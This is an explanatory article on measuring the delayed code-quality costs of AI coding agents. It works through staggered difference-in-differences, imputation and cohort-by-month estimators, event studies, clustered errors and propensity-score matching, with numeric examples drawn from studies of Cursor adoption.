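# Measuring the delayed quality costs of AI coding agents with staggered difference-in-differences and matched controls

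## What is a delayed quality cost, and why is a before-and-after comparison not enough to measure it?

A coding agent, such as Cursor or Claude Code, is an AI system that edits several files, runs commands and proposes whole changes to a software project with limited human steering. Software projects began using agents at different times from about 2024 onwards, and some never did. Researchers use these differences to estimate how agents affect code quality. They take the change in each adopting project and subtract the change over the same months in similar projects that did not adopt. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and they call adoption staggered when projects start at different times. He, Miller and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Cursor in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* and reported a brief increase in output and a lasting rise in two measures of poor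 code.

The unit of comparison is usually the repository, which is the stored code and full change history of one project. Developers change a repository through commits, which are saved sets of edits, each with an author, a date and a short message. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project's main version, and other people can review the edits before they are merged.

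An agent takes over much of this routine. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the files, edits them, runs the tests, edits again if they fail, and submits the result as a commit or pull request. Agents can produce a lot of code this way. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, cite a compiler project at the AI company Anthropic in which Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. They doubt that people can review all the code produced at that rate.

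### Why the cost comes later

A code change brings its benefit as soon as the new feature works, but much of its cost comes later, when somebody next has to alter the code. Programmers call this technical debt, a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for code that is quick to add but hard to change. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software*, Molnar and Motogna (2020) divide the debt into principal and interest. The principal is the work it would take to repair the code. The interest, which makes up most of a delayed quality cost, is the extra effort that every later change requires until someone repairs the code.

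Duplicated code is a simple case. Suppose an agent writes a new function that does the same job as one already in the project. Nothing breaks that day, but a developer who later fixes a bug in the original may miss the copy, as *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) warns.

Liu and colleagues describe a case in librealsense, an Intel library, where GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a script with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the script failed when it ran. A maintainer didn't add the definition until more than three weeks later. Across the 302,600 AI-authored commits that Liu and colleagues collected, 22.7% of the problems they could track from the commit that introduced them were still in the latest version of the code. This shows that problems can remain for some time, but people leave problems behind too, so the figure doesn't measure how many would have existed without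 AI.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python repositories. They gave agents each later task twice, once on top of the human developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work, but this disadvantage disappeared where the inherited code still passed all its earlier tests and the next task was not already solved. In this experiment, the extra difficulty came mainly from behaviour that the agent had broken and not fixed. Convoluted code played little part, at least when the next maintainer was also an agent and the repositories were small (the median had 1,744 lines). The measures used in most repository studies may not capture this well, because none of them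 counts failing tests.

### Three measures of code

Measuring interest directly would require a record of how much longer each later change took than it should have, which public repositories don't have. Researchers therefore measure the code itself each month, using static analysis tools, which read code without running it. A static-analysis warning is a possible problem that such a tool reports. For example, in one commit by Claude, a checker called ESLint reported that a list of settings defined the key "lazyConnect" twice.

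He and colleagues used SonarQube, a static analyser from SonarSource, and added up its warnings about security, reliability and maintainability. Some warnings are false alarms, so the researchers treat the total as an estimate of the effort needed to review possible problems. SonarQube also assigns a repair time to each warning. SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics* defines a project's technical debt as the sum of those times over all maintainability warnings, which is an estimate of the principal. The interest on that principal depends on how often someone needs to work on the code.

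Duplicated-line density is the share of a project's lines that belong to a repeated block. In most languages, SonarQube counts a block as repeated when at least 100 successive tokens (words and symbols), spread over at least ten lines, appear more than once. If one such 15-line block appears twice in a 1,000-line project, the project has 30 duplicated lines and a density of 3%.

Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow. SonarSource designed it to replace an older score, cyclomatic complexity, which counts the paths through a function. Campbell, in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, gives the rules. Add one point for each break in the top-to-bottom flow, such as a loop or a condition. Add further points when one such structure sits inside another. Add nothing for shorthand that makes code easier to read. Here is a short Python function that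 totals the fees on late orders, scored by hand:

```python
def late_fees(orders, today):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:            # +1  loop
        if order.due < today:       # +2  condition, one level deep
            if order.member:        # +3  condition, two levels deep
                total += 1
            else:                   # +1  alternative branch
                total += 5
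    return total                    # score: 7
```

The next version computes the same total and scores 3:

```python
def late_fees(orders, today):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:            # +1
        total += fee(order, today)
    return total

def fee(order, today):
    if order.due >= today:          # +1
        return 0
    if order.member:                # +1
        return 1
    return 5
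```

Cyclomatic complexity gives the opposite ranking, with 4 for the nested version and 5 for the flat one, because splitting a function in two adds a path. By default, the *readability-function-cognitive-complexity* check in LLVM, an open-source compiler project, flags a function only when its score exceeds 25. The repository studies use the total over the whole codebase, so a project's complexity can rise simply because the project grows.

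### Two comparisons that fail

Suppose a repository has 200 warnings in the month before it adopts an agent and 290 some months later. A similar repository that never adopts one goes from 180 to 216 over the same period.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 200 | 290 | +90 |
| Control | 180 | 216 | +36 |
| Gap | 20 | 74 | +54 |

The obvious estimate of the agent's effect is the adopter's own change of 90 warnings. That is correct only if the adopter would have stayed at 200 without the agent, and software projects rarely stay the same. Molnar and Motogna ran SonarQube over the entire release history of three Java programs, before coding agents existed. The text editor jEdit went from 1,177 maintainability warnings in 2000 to 9,249 in 2018, and the mind-mapping program FreeMind went from 185 in 2000 to 3,386 in 2016. jEdit gained about 37 warnings a month on average,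 so a before-and-after study with a six-month window would have attributed about 220 warnings to any new tool its developers adopted.

The growth was also uneven, with most of the debt added in milestone releases that introduced features. A team may well try an agent just as it starts on a milestone, and a before-and-after comparison would then combine the effects of the agent and the milestone.

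Comparing adopters with non-adopters after adoption removes the effect of growth, since both kept growing. In the table this gives 290 − 216 = 74 warnings. But the adopter already had 20 more warnings before it had an agent, and real adopters differ from other projects by much more. He and colleagues chose controls that resembled the adopters, yet at the time of adoption the adopters were still younger (496 days old on average, against 681) and had about four times as many pull requests. A few very large repositories raise those averages, and the gaps are modest relative to the spread within each group, but they existed before the treatment.

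Economists call the resulting error selection bias, and it can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Sant'Anna (2026), in *Introduction to Difference-in-Differences*, gives an example with four workers, two of whom take a training course that raises their wages by 4.5 on average. The low earners enrol, so after the course the trained workers earn 25.5 and the untrained workers 31, which makes the training appear to lower wages by 5.5. Before the course, the trained workers earned 19 and the untrained workers 29. Wages therefore rose by 6.5 for the trained workers and by 2 for the untrained workers, and the difference between these changes is the correct 4.5.

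### Difference-in-differences with two groups and two periods

The same subtraction works for the repositories. The adopter gained 90 warnings and the control gained 36, a difference of 54. Reading down the table gives the same result, since the gap between the two widened from 20 before to 74 after. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, the current guide for practitioners, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) call this form with two groups and two periods well understood.

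Subtracting 36 assumes that, without the agent, the adopter would have gone from 200 to 236. The estimated effect is the difference between that hypothetical 236 and the actual 290.

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, state the claim in general form. Write Y₁ for a repository's warnings before the adoption date and Y₂ for its warnings after. Write Y(1) for the outcome with adoption and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The quantity that the studies want is the average effect on adopters, which econometricians abbreviate as ATT:

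ATT = E[ Y₂(1) − Y₂(0) | adopters ]

Here E stands for the average over the group named after the bar. The first term is in the data. The second is not, and no larger sample will supply it, because a repository that adopted has no second history in which it did not. Difference-in-differences fills the hole with an assumption called parallel trends: without adoption, adopters' outcomes would on average have changed as the controls' did. As a formula:

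E[ Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | adopters ] = E[ Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | controls ]

Every term on the right is observable because controls never adopt. On the left, the adopters' Y₁(0) is also observable if the agent had no effect before the recorded adoption date. Only their Y₂(0) is missing, and solving the equation for it gives 200 + 36 = 236 in the example. The method also assumes that one repository's adoption does not change another repository's code.

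The parallel trends assumption requires that the difference between adopters and controls would have stayed constant without the agent. Adopters may be larger, busier or messier than controls to any degree, because a constant difference drops out when each repository's starting value is subtracted. The assumption fails if, for example, teams tend to adopt agents when they are about to expand their projects. Adopters would then have diverged from the controls anyway, and the calculation would count that divergence as an effect of the agent. As He and colleagues note, nobody can test the assumption directly, because nobody can observe how adopters would have developed without the agent. Data from before adoption can only make it more or less believable.

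The average effect on adopters describes only the projects that chose to adopt, so it does not predict what an agent would do in the projects that declined. It usually gives each project equal weight, so a hobby project counts as much as a large framework. The choice of weights can change the estimate considerably. In Sant'Anna's example of an American health-insurance expansion, the estimated effect on deaths per 100,000 people is +0.1 when every county counts equally and −2.6 when counties are weighted by population. These estimates measure different averages, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

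### Counts or percentages

The same four numbers give a different effect if we compare percentage changes instead of absolute ones. The control rose from 180 to 216, an increase of 36 warnings, or 20%. If the adopter would also have grown by 20%, it would have reached 240 instead of 236, and the effect is 50 warnings. Researchers usually do this calculation in logarithms, where equal percentage changes become equal differences. The adopter grew by a factor of 1.45 and the control by a factor of 1.20. The logarithms of those factors differ by 0.189, which converts back to e^0.189 = 1.208, an effect of about +21%. He et al. report their results this way, partly because a few huge repositories would otherwise dominate the averages.

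Parallel trends in counts and parallel trends in logarithms are different assumptions. In the example they cannot both be true, because they imply different untreated outcomes for the adopter, 236 and 240, and the true value may be neither. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that parallel trends holds on every such scale if adoption is as good as random, if untreated outcomes do not shift over time, or if the population is a mixture of those two cases. These conditions are unlikely to hold for repositories that grow every month and whose developers choose their own tools.

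The two calculations differ little when the adopter starts with 200 warnings and the control with 180, but the disagreement grows with the difference in size. If the control instead went from 2,000 warnings to 2,400, also a rise of 20%, the calculation in logarithms would still give +21%. In counts, the adopter would be expected to gain 400 warnings and reach 600, so its actual total of 290 would imply that the agent had removed 310.

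## How does the design produce an estimate when projects adopt at different times?

The subtraction in the previous section needs a "before" and an "after" that both repositories share. Staggered adoption provides no shared date, because adopters in the Cursor study started in different months between January 2024 and March 2025, and a repository that never adopts has no "after" of its own. Researchers therefore record every repository every month. For each month after an adoption, they choose other repositories to estimate what would have happened to the adopter without the tool. An older regression method relies on poor comparisons for this estimate, and the resulting error is worst when an effect grows over time, as a delayed decline in quality would.

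### The monthly panel

The data form a panel, in which each row records one repository's warnings and complexity in one month and whether it has adopted yet. He and colleagues' main panel has 21,699 rows covering January 2024 to August 2025, and 4,481 of them come from repositories that had already adopted. A complete panel of their 1,973 repositories over 20 months would have 39,460 rows, so nearly half the possible rows are missing, which makes the panel unbalanced.

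Repositories that adopted in the same month form a cohort. Event time counts months from adoption, so 0 is the adoption month, −1 is the month before and +3 is three months after. The methods below treat adoption as permanent, so a repository whose developers drop the agent after two weeks still counts as an adopter.

An example with three repositories can show how each method works. One adopts an agent in month 2, one adopts in month 4 and one never does. Without an agent, each would gain 5 warnings a month. The agent adds 10 warnings in the adoption month, 20 in the next month and 30 in the month after.

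| Warnings | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter, actual | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 |
| Early adopter, without the agent | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| Late adopter, actual | 60 | 65 | 70 | 85 |
| Late adopter, without the agent | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Never-adopter | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 |

A researcher would see only the "actual" rows and the never-adopter. The true effects are 10, 20 and 30 for the early adopter and 10 for the late one, an average of 17.5 over the four months of agent use.

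### The two-way fixed effects regression

For a long time the standard tool was a single regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βₜ + τDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the number of warnings in repository i in month t. The constants αᵢ absorb permanent differences between repositories, and the constants βₜ absorb changes that affect all repositories in a given month. Dᵢₜ is 1 from the adoption month onwards and 0 before it, εᵢₜ is the error, and τ is meant to be the effect of the agent. The method is called two-way fixed effects, after the two sets of constants. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) found regressions of this type in 20% of the empirical articles that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2012.

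The regression gives τ = 5 when fitted to the two adopters in the table. This is less than a third of the true average and smaller than any of the four effects that went into it.

The problem is easiest to see between months 3 and 4. The late adopter starts using the agent and gains 15 warnings, 10 of them from the agent. The early adopter has the agent in both months, so its D does not change, and the regression uses it as a control. It also gains 15 warnings, but only 5 are ordinary growth. The other 10 come from its own agent, whose effect rose from 20 to 30. Subtracting all 15 from the late adopter's gain gives an effect of zero, when the agent actually added 10 warnings.

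Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that τ is always a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. With just the two adopters there are two such comparisons:

- **Early adopter against late adopter, months 2–3 minus month 1.** The early adopter rises from 100 to an average of 122.5, and the late adopter rises from 60 to 67.5. The difference is 22.5 − 7.5 = 15, which is correct, because the early adopter's effects in those months are 10 and 20.
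- **Late adopter against early adopter, month 4 minus months 2–3.** The late adopter rises by 17.5 and the early adopter by 22.5. The difference is −5, when the true effect is +10.

The two comparisons get equal weight here, so their average is (15 − 5)/2 = 5. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021) call the second type a "forbidden comparison" in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille reached the same result from another direction. They wrote τ as a weighted sum of the true effects and worked out the weights. When every repository has a row for every month, the weight on a month of agent use is proportional to

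Dᵢₜ − (repository i's average D) − (month t's average D) + (overall average D).

For the early adopter in month 4 this is 1 − 0.75 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.25, and for the other three months of agent use it is +0.25. After scaling so that they sum to one, the weights are ½, ½, −½ and ½, and

½(10) + ½(20) − ½(30) + ½(10) = 5.

When an effect has a negative weight, increasing it lowers the estimate. If the early adopter's month-4 effect were 60 instead of 30, τ would be −10, and a researcher would conclude that the agent removes warnings. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille give an example in which true effects of 1, 1 and 4 produce an estimate of −½.

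This problem does not arise if the effect stays constant after adoption, because the early adopter's effect would then not change between months 3 and 4, and the forbidden comparison would not distort the estimate. But *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of this literature, says that constant effects over time are often implausible. They are especially implausible here because technical debt accumulates. The negative weights fall on the long-run effects that a study of delayed costs is meant to measure.

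The error can be large in real data too. Goodman-Bacon (2018), the working-paper version of the same article, re-examined a study of American divorce reforms and female suicide. The regression estimated about 3 fewer suicides per million women, but the average effect after the reforms was closer to 5 fewer.

Never-adopters reduce the problem because they supply legitimate comparisons. Adding the never-adopter from the table raises τ from 5 to 11, and adding a second one like it raises τ to 12.5 and removes the negative weight. This is consistent with a proof by Borusyak and colleagues that, in a complete panel, no weight is negative exactly when the never-adopters have at least as many rows before the first adoption as the adopters have untreated rows from that date on. Even when no weight is negative, the weights need not be sensible. In this case τ never gets above 15, however many never-adopters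 a researcher adds.

Having more controls than adopters may therefore not be enough. In the Cursor study, the recorded adoptions begin in January 2024, the panel's first month, and most adopters started in August 2024 or later. So the controls have hardly any rows from before the first adoption, while the adopters have many untreated rows after that adoption.

### The imputation estimator

Borusyak and colleagues avoid forbidden comparisons by keeping every row with an active agent out of the regression. Their method has three steps.

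**Step 1: fit the constants on untreated rows only.** These are all the never-adopters' rows plus the adopters' rows from before adoption:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βₜ + εᵢₜ, for rows with Dᵢₜ = 0

The case has eight such rows: one from the early adopter, three from the late adopter and four from the never-adopter. With month 1 as the starting point, the repository constants are 100, 60 and 80, and the month constants are 0, 5, 10 and 15.

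**Step 2: predict what each adopter would have had without the agent, and subtract.**

Ŷᵢₜ(0) = α̂ᵢ + β̂ₜ

τ̂ᵢₜ = Yᵢₜ − Ŷᵢₜ(0)

The hats mark estimates. For the early adopter in month 4, the prediction is 100 + 15 = 115 and the actual number is 145, so the estimated effect is 30.

| Row | Actual | Predicted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter, month 2 | 115 | 105 | 10 |
| Early adopter, month 3 | 130 | 110 | 20 |
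| Early adopter, month 4 | 145 | 115 | 30 |
| Late adopter, month 4 | 85 | 75 | 10 |

In **step 3**, the researcher chooses weights and averages the effects. Equal weights on all four rows give 17.5, the average effect on adopters. Averaging only the rows at one event time gives the effect that many months after adoption, which is 10 at event time 0, 20 at +1 and 30 at +2.

The comparison group in any month consists of the repositories that have not yet adopted an agent. In months 2 and 3 that includes the late adopter, and in month 4 only the never-adopter remains. Without the never-adopter, there would be no month 4 data from a repository without an agent, so the method could not estimate β₄ and would give no effects for that month, whereas the older regression would still give an estimate.

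The baseline is an average over all of an adopter's months before adoption. For the late adopter, the month-4 estimate works out as

(85 − average of 60, 65 and 70) − (95 − average of 80, 85 and 90) = 20 − 10 = 10.

For the estimate to be unbiased, parallel trends must hold for every repository in every month, including the months before adoption. The agent must also have had no effect before the recorded adoption date. If developers had already been using it for a month by then, the baseline would include some of the warnings it caused, and the estimate would normally be too small. Researchers who suspect this can use an earlier adoption date.

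Many studies add other variables, called covariates, to step 1 so that the prediction can also depend on how a project is developing. Borusyak et al. require that the treatment not affect these covariates. The study by He et al. includes project age, contributors, stars, new issues and lines of code. Lines of code are a problem because an agent can change how much code a project has. When it does, step 2 predicts how many warnings an untreated project of the same size would have, so the estimate leaves out part of the increase in warnings that comes from having more code.

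### The cohort-by-month estimator

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, start from the simple subtraction with two groups and two periods and repeat it many times. For the cohort that adopted in month k, the effect in a later month t is

ATT(k, t) = E[ Yₜ − Yₖ₋₁ | cohort k ] − E[ Yₜ − Yₖ₋₁ | controls ]

The baseline is the single month before adoption, k − 1. The controls can be the never-adopters alone, or all repositories that have not adopted by month t. With the never-adopter as the control, the case gives:

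| Cohort and month | Change in cohort | Change in control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-2 cohort in month 2 | 115 − 100 = 15 | 85 − 80 = 5 | 10 |
| Month-2 cohort in month 3 | 130 − 100 = 30 | 90 − 80 = 10 | 20 |
| Month-2 cohort in month 4 | 145 − 100 = 45 | 95 − 80 = 15 | 30 |
| Month-4 cohort in month 4 | 85 − 70 = 15 | 95 − 90 = 5 | 10 |

*Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) points out that this is also a form of imputation. The predicted outcome is the adopter's own baseline plus the average change in the controls. For the early adopter in month 4, the prediction is 100 + 15 = 115.

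He and colleagues use not-yet-adopters as well as never-adopters as controls, which gives them a larger comparison group. But as *Beyond Parallel Trends* (2025) notes, the pool can shrink in later periods as more groups adopt, so the estimates furthest from adoption may have the fewest controls.

The researcher then has to average the cohort effects, and the choice of weights affects the result even when every cohort effect is correct. In *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods* (2025), Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend averaging within each cohort first, then across cohorts weighted by size. That gives 20 for the early cohort, 10 for the late one and 15 overall. He et al. weight all the cohort-months after adoption by cohort size, which gives 17.5 from the same cohort effects. Their average gives more weight to cohorts with a longer history of agent use, so it will usually be larger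 if effects grow over time.

The method is unbiased only if parallel trends hold between each cohort and its controls from the baseline month onwards. When the controls are never-adopters, the trends need not be parallel before then. As with imputation, the agent must also have had no effect by the baseline month. He et al. allow for one month of early use when they apply this estimator. For imputation, they only exclude that month from their test of earlier trends, so it remains part of the baseline if it is among the untreated rows in step 1.

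Parallel trends may be plausible only among similar repositories. Callaway and Sant'Anna account for this by estimating each repository's propensity score, the probability p that it adopts given its history. They weight each control in proportion to p/(1 − p), which is 1 for a control with a 50% probability of adopting and 0.11 for one with a 10% probability. He et al. use a different version, in which a regression on the controls predicts how much a repository with given characteristics would have changed without adopting. These characteristics are measured before adoption, so an agent cannot have altered them.

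### Where the two methods part

Both methods recover the true effects in this example because its numbers contain no noise and satisfy parallel trends exactly. Data from real repositories don't meet these conditions, so the choice of baseline affects the estimate. The next table shows the late adopter's estimated month-4 effect under three different changes to its history. The true effect is 10 in each case.

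| What happens to the late adopter | Imputation | Cohort-by-month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 10 | 10 |
| 6 stray warnings appear in month 3 and are gone in month 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 stray warnings appear in month 3 and stay | 14 | 10 |
| Warnings would grow by 8 a month without the agent, instead of 5 | 16 | 13 |

Imputation averages over the whole baseline, so one unusual month distorts the estimate less. Borusyak and colleagues prove that their estimator is the most precise unbiased linear estimator when errors have equal variance and are uncorrelated across both months and repositories. In their simulations, the estimates from alternative methods had standard deviations 1.3 to 3.6 times as large. They found that most of this advantage remained when errors were correlated over time.

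But warnings that appear in March are usually still there in April unless somebody fixes them, so the third row of the table is at least as realistic as the second. The last row is more worrying because the adopter was already diverging from the control before it adopted the agent. Both methods count this divergence as an effect of the agent, and imputation counts twice as much of it because the middle of its baseline is earlier. A longer baseline would widen the gap between the two estimates.

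Small cohorts are another reason to prefer imputation. The cohort-by-month method estimates effects separately for each cohort, and many of the Cursor cohorts have fewer than 100 repositories. The choice of method matters because the two give different results for warnings and complexity in the Cursor data.

### The event-study plot

An event study shows the estimated effect at each event time, usually as a row of dots with vertical bars for uncertainty. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) applies the design to the structure of Java programs and plots six months on either side of adoption. If adoption did lasting harm to quality, the dots after adoption would stay above zero, and if the harm accumulated, they would keep rising.

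The set of projects varies between dots. In the small case, the dot at event time 0 averages both adopters, while the dots at +1 and +2 come from the early adopter alone. If the agent added a constant 30 warnings to the early adopter and a constant 10 to the late one, the plot would rise from 20 to 30 even though neither project's effect changed. Borusyak and colleagues suggest calculating the dots only for repositories that appear at all the event times being compared.

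The last cohort in the Cursor plots adopted in March 2025, and the data end in August 2025, which is event time +5 for that cohort. It therefore contributes nothing to the dot at +6, at the right-hand edge of the plots.

### The pre-trend test

The dots to the left of adoption serve as a placebo. The agent was not there yet, so its "effect" should be zero. To estimate them, He and colleagues return to the untreated rows and add a separate coefficient for each event time from −6 to −2:

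Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βₜ + τ₋₆(event time −6) + … + τ₋₂(event time −2) + εᵢₜ

Each bracket is 1 for an adopter's row at that event time and 0 for all other rows. The paper's version also includes the covariates. The month just before adoption has no coefficient of its own because a developer may try Cursor before committing the configuration file that marks adoption.

The late adopter in the case has three months of data before adoption. Measured against month 3, its placebo effect is (65 − 70) − (85 − 90) = 0 in month 2 and also 0 in month 1. If its warnings had been growing by 8 a month instead of 5, the placebo effects would have been −6 in month 1 and −3 in month 2, an upward trend before adoption.

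A Wald test then checks whether the coefficients could all be zero. It combines their sizes, standard errors and correlations into one statistic. A large value is evidence against parallel trends or against the assumption that adoption had no effect before it happened. A small value means the test found no clear divergence, which may only reflect a lack of data.

Researchers used to estimate the effects before and after adoption in one two-way fixed effects regression, which assumes that the effect at a given event time is the same in every cohort. When it isn't, differences between cohorts can bias the pre-adoption estimates, creating a false divergence or hiding a real one. Using only untreated rows prevents this bias.

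Because the two calculations are separate, the dots on the plot have different baselines. Those before adoption are measured against the last month or so before adoption, and those from adoption onward are measured against the average of all the months before it. Suppose the agent has no effect on the late adopter whose warnings grow by 8 a month. Its dots before adoption are −6, −3 and 0. A straight line would continue to +3, but the imputation estimate for the adoption month is +6. The plot shows a jump above the line that comes entirely from the change of baseline.

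### Standard errors clustered by repository

A repository with unexpectedly many warnings in May will probably have too many in June as well. Its rows are not independent pieces of evidence, and a formula that treated them as independent would make the estimate look more precise than it is. Studies therefore cluster their standard errors by repository. With vᵢₜ for the weight of a row in the final estimate and eᵢₜ for its estimated error, the variance is

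Σᵢ ( Σₜ vᵢₜ eᵢₜ )²

The inner sum adds the errors within one repository before squaring. If a repository is off by 3 warnings in each of six months, and each row has a weight of 1, it contributes (6 × 3)² = 324. Treating the months as independent would give 6 × 3² = 54, and a standard error less than half as large. Errors that cancel within a repository make the sum smaller. Clustering assumes that repositories are independent of each other, which may be false when one team runs several of them.

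Imputation makes standard errors harder to calculate because each project's month with an agent gets its own estimated effect, which fits that observation perfectly and leaves no error to put into the formula. Borusyak and colleagues therefore replace the individual effects with an average for a larger group, by default a cohort in a given month, and treat each observation's distance from that average as error. Some of that distance is a real difference in effects, so in large samples the standard errors tend to be too large.

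### From logarithms to percentages

The worked case uses counts, but the Cursor study works in logarithms. The steps are the same. An estimate b is then the average gap between the logarithms of the actual and predicted outcomes, and it converts back to a percentage change as in the previous section:

100(e^b − 1)%.

He and colleagues' imputation estimate for warnings is b = 0.2644, which means an increase of 30.26%, since e^0.2644 = 1.3026. When b is small, it is approximately the fractional increase (0.02 is about 2%), but the gap widens as b grows, and b = 1 means an increase of 172%.

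The standard error of b is 0.0511, so an approximate 95% interval for b runs from 0.164 to 0.365, which converts to between 18% and 44% more warnings. The "±6.66%" that He et al. print beside the estimate is one standard error, not a 95% margin.

The percentage describes the change in a typical repository, not the change in the total number of warnings. If one project goes from a predicted 10 warnings to 20 and another stays at 10,000, averaging the logarithms gives an increase of 41%, while the total rises by 0.1%.

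Zero has no logarithm, so researchers often add 1 to every outcome before taking logs, as Larsen and Moghaddam do. They note that this makes the conversion to a percentage change only approximate. The error is small for a project with thousands of warnings. But when a project goes from 1 warning to 2, adding 1 turns this into a rise from 2 to 3, so the formula gives an increase of 50% when the true increase is 100%.

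## How are the never-adopting controls chosen, and what can matching not fix?

He and colleagues used propensity-score matching to find never-adopters whose recent history resembled that of projects that adopted Cursor. This method pairs each adopter with never-adopters that had a similar estimated probability of adopting. A random sample of GitHub repositories would be a poor control group because many are nearly dormant, and a dormant project gains few warnings whatever tools its developers use.

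### From 800,000 candidates to 1,172 controls

The candidates were all GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like. Adopters had to meet the same threshold. Each of the eight main adoption months, from August 2024 to March 2025, had between 763,000 and 818,000 candidates. GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity, supplied each candidate's age and eight monthly counts: active users, stars, forks (copies that other users make), releases, pull requests, issues, comments and total events.

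For each month's cohort, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which converts these numbers into a probability p of adopting:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + βTₜ₋₁ + Γ₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + Γ₆Xₜ₋₆ + Θ(Xₜ₋₇ + Xₜ₋₈ + …)

T is the repository's age and X is the list of eight counts. Each of the last six months has its own coefficients, so the model can distinguish a project that rose from 10 pull requests a month to 60 from one that fell from 110 to 60. The last term adds up the counts from all earlier months as a measure of the project's overall scale.

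Adopters are so rare that the researchers sampled at most 10,000 candidate controls for each cohort. Sampling makes adoption look more common than it is, which raises every repository's estimated probability of adopting, but it hardly changes which repositories have similar probabilities.

He et al. then matched each adopter with the three never-adopters that had the nearest scores and the same main programming language. One or two controls per adopter is more common, but they found that with only one, many adopters shared the same control. Matching 806 adopters with three controls each produced 2,418 matches, drawn from 1,380 different repositories. The main regression includes 801 of the adopters and 1,172 of the controls, a loss of less than 1% of the adopters and 15% of the controls. Uneven losses like these can undo some of the similarity that matching created.

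Two repositories can also have the same propensity score for different reasons, one because it is young and growing fast, the other because it is old and popular. If the model is right, matching on the score makes the groups similar on average, but two paired repositories may still be very different. Larsen and Moghaddam compared projects more directly, matching 90 Java adopters one to one with the most similar of 580 never-adopters on six features, including repository size. They also ruled out pairs whose propensity scores were too far apart. With such a small pool, the groups still differed in repository size and number of commits by more than the usual limit of 0.1 standard deviations.

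### What an AUC of 0.83 to 0.91 shows

He et al. report that their eight models had AUC values between 0.83 and 0.91, which they describe as strong performance. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adopter has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-adopter, as *Propensity score to detect baseline imbalance in cluster randomized trials* explains. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

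A high AUC shows that adopters differed from other projects before matching, but not that the model includes every difference that matters. *An Evaluation Toolkit to Guide Model Selection and Cohort Definition* (2019) points out that the AUC should be 0.5 in a properly randomised trial, where there is no confounding to remove. Compared with that, an AUC of 0.91 indicates how much imbalance the matching has to remove.

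The AUC also indicates overlap, meaning how many never-adopters have scores as high as the adopters'. If the scores, measured as log-odds, follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, then with an AUC of 0.91, about 290 of every 10,000 never-adopting candidates would score above the average adopter. With an AUC of 0.99, only about 5 would. In the simulations of *How do dataset characteristics affect the performance of propensity score methods* (2022), poor overlap greatly affected the power of matching methods, or their chance of detecting a real effect.

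*Patient-Reported Health Status and Clinical Outcomes After CTO-PCI Versus Optimal Medical Therapy*, which compares two treatments for blocked heart arteries, had poor overlap between its treatment groups. Its propensity model had an AUC of 0.862, well within the range in the Cursor study. Weighting patients by their propensity scores produced a largest weight of 33.5, and the weighted data held about as much information as 45 unweighted patients. The Cursor study has a far larger pool to draw on, and its matched controls' scores are only slightly lower than the adopters', so overlap seems adequate there.

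Overfitting may account for some of the AUC. The formula has 57 slopes: one for age, 48 for the six recent months and eight for older history. Only 166 of the 801 adopters started before November 2024, so the models for August, September and October averaged at most about 55 adopters each. A model with more slopes than adopters can fit quirks of individual projects and would probably predict less well on projects it was not fitted to.

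He et al. also report McFadden's pseudo-R², which measures how much the predictors improve the fit over a model that gives every repository the same probability of adopting Cursor. It was between 0.14 and 0.27, so much about adoption remained unexplained. This could be harmless if, for example, one developer happened to hear about Cursor and an otherwise identical developer didn't, because comparing their projects would be close to an experiment. But if a team adopted Cursor because it had just raised money for a rewrite, its code would have changed anyway, and GH Archive might contain no sign of the plan. The pseudo-R² would be the same in both cases. He et al. name developer expertise, team practices, project complexity and organisational culture as possible hidden causes.

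### Reading the balance table

After matching, researchers check whether the two groups look alike. He et al. use the normalised difference, which divides the gap between the means by a typical standard deviation:

(adopters' mean − controls' mean) / √( (adopters' variance + controls' variance) / 2 )

They treat anything below 0.25 in size as acceptable and anything below 0.1 as good. Here are six of their nine measures at the time of adoption:

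| | Adopters' mean | Controls' mean | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in days | 496 | 681 | −0.207 |
| Total events | 10,103 | 2,443 | 0.171 |
| Pull requests | 1,076 | 266 | 0.158 |
| Stars | 1,057 | 335 | 0.130 |
| Forks | 196 | 64 | 0.079 |
| Releases | 27.5 | 25.4 | 0.006 |

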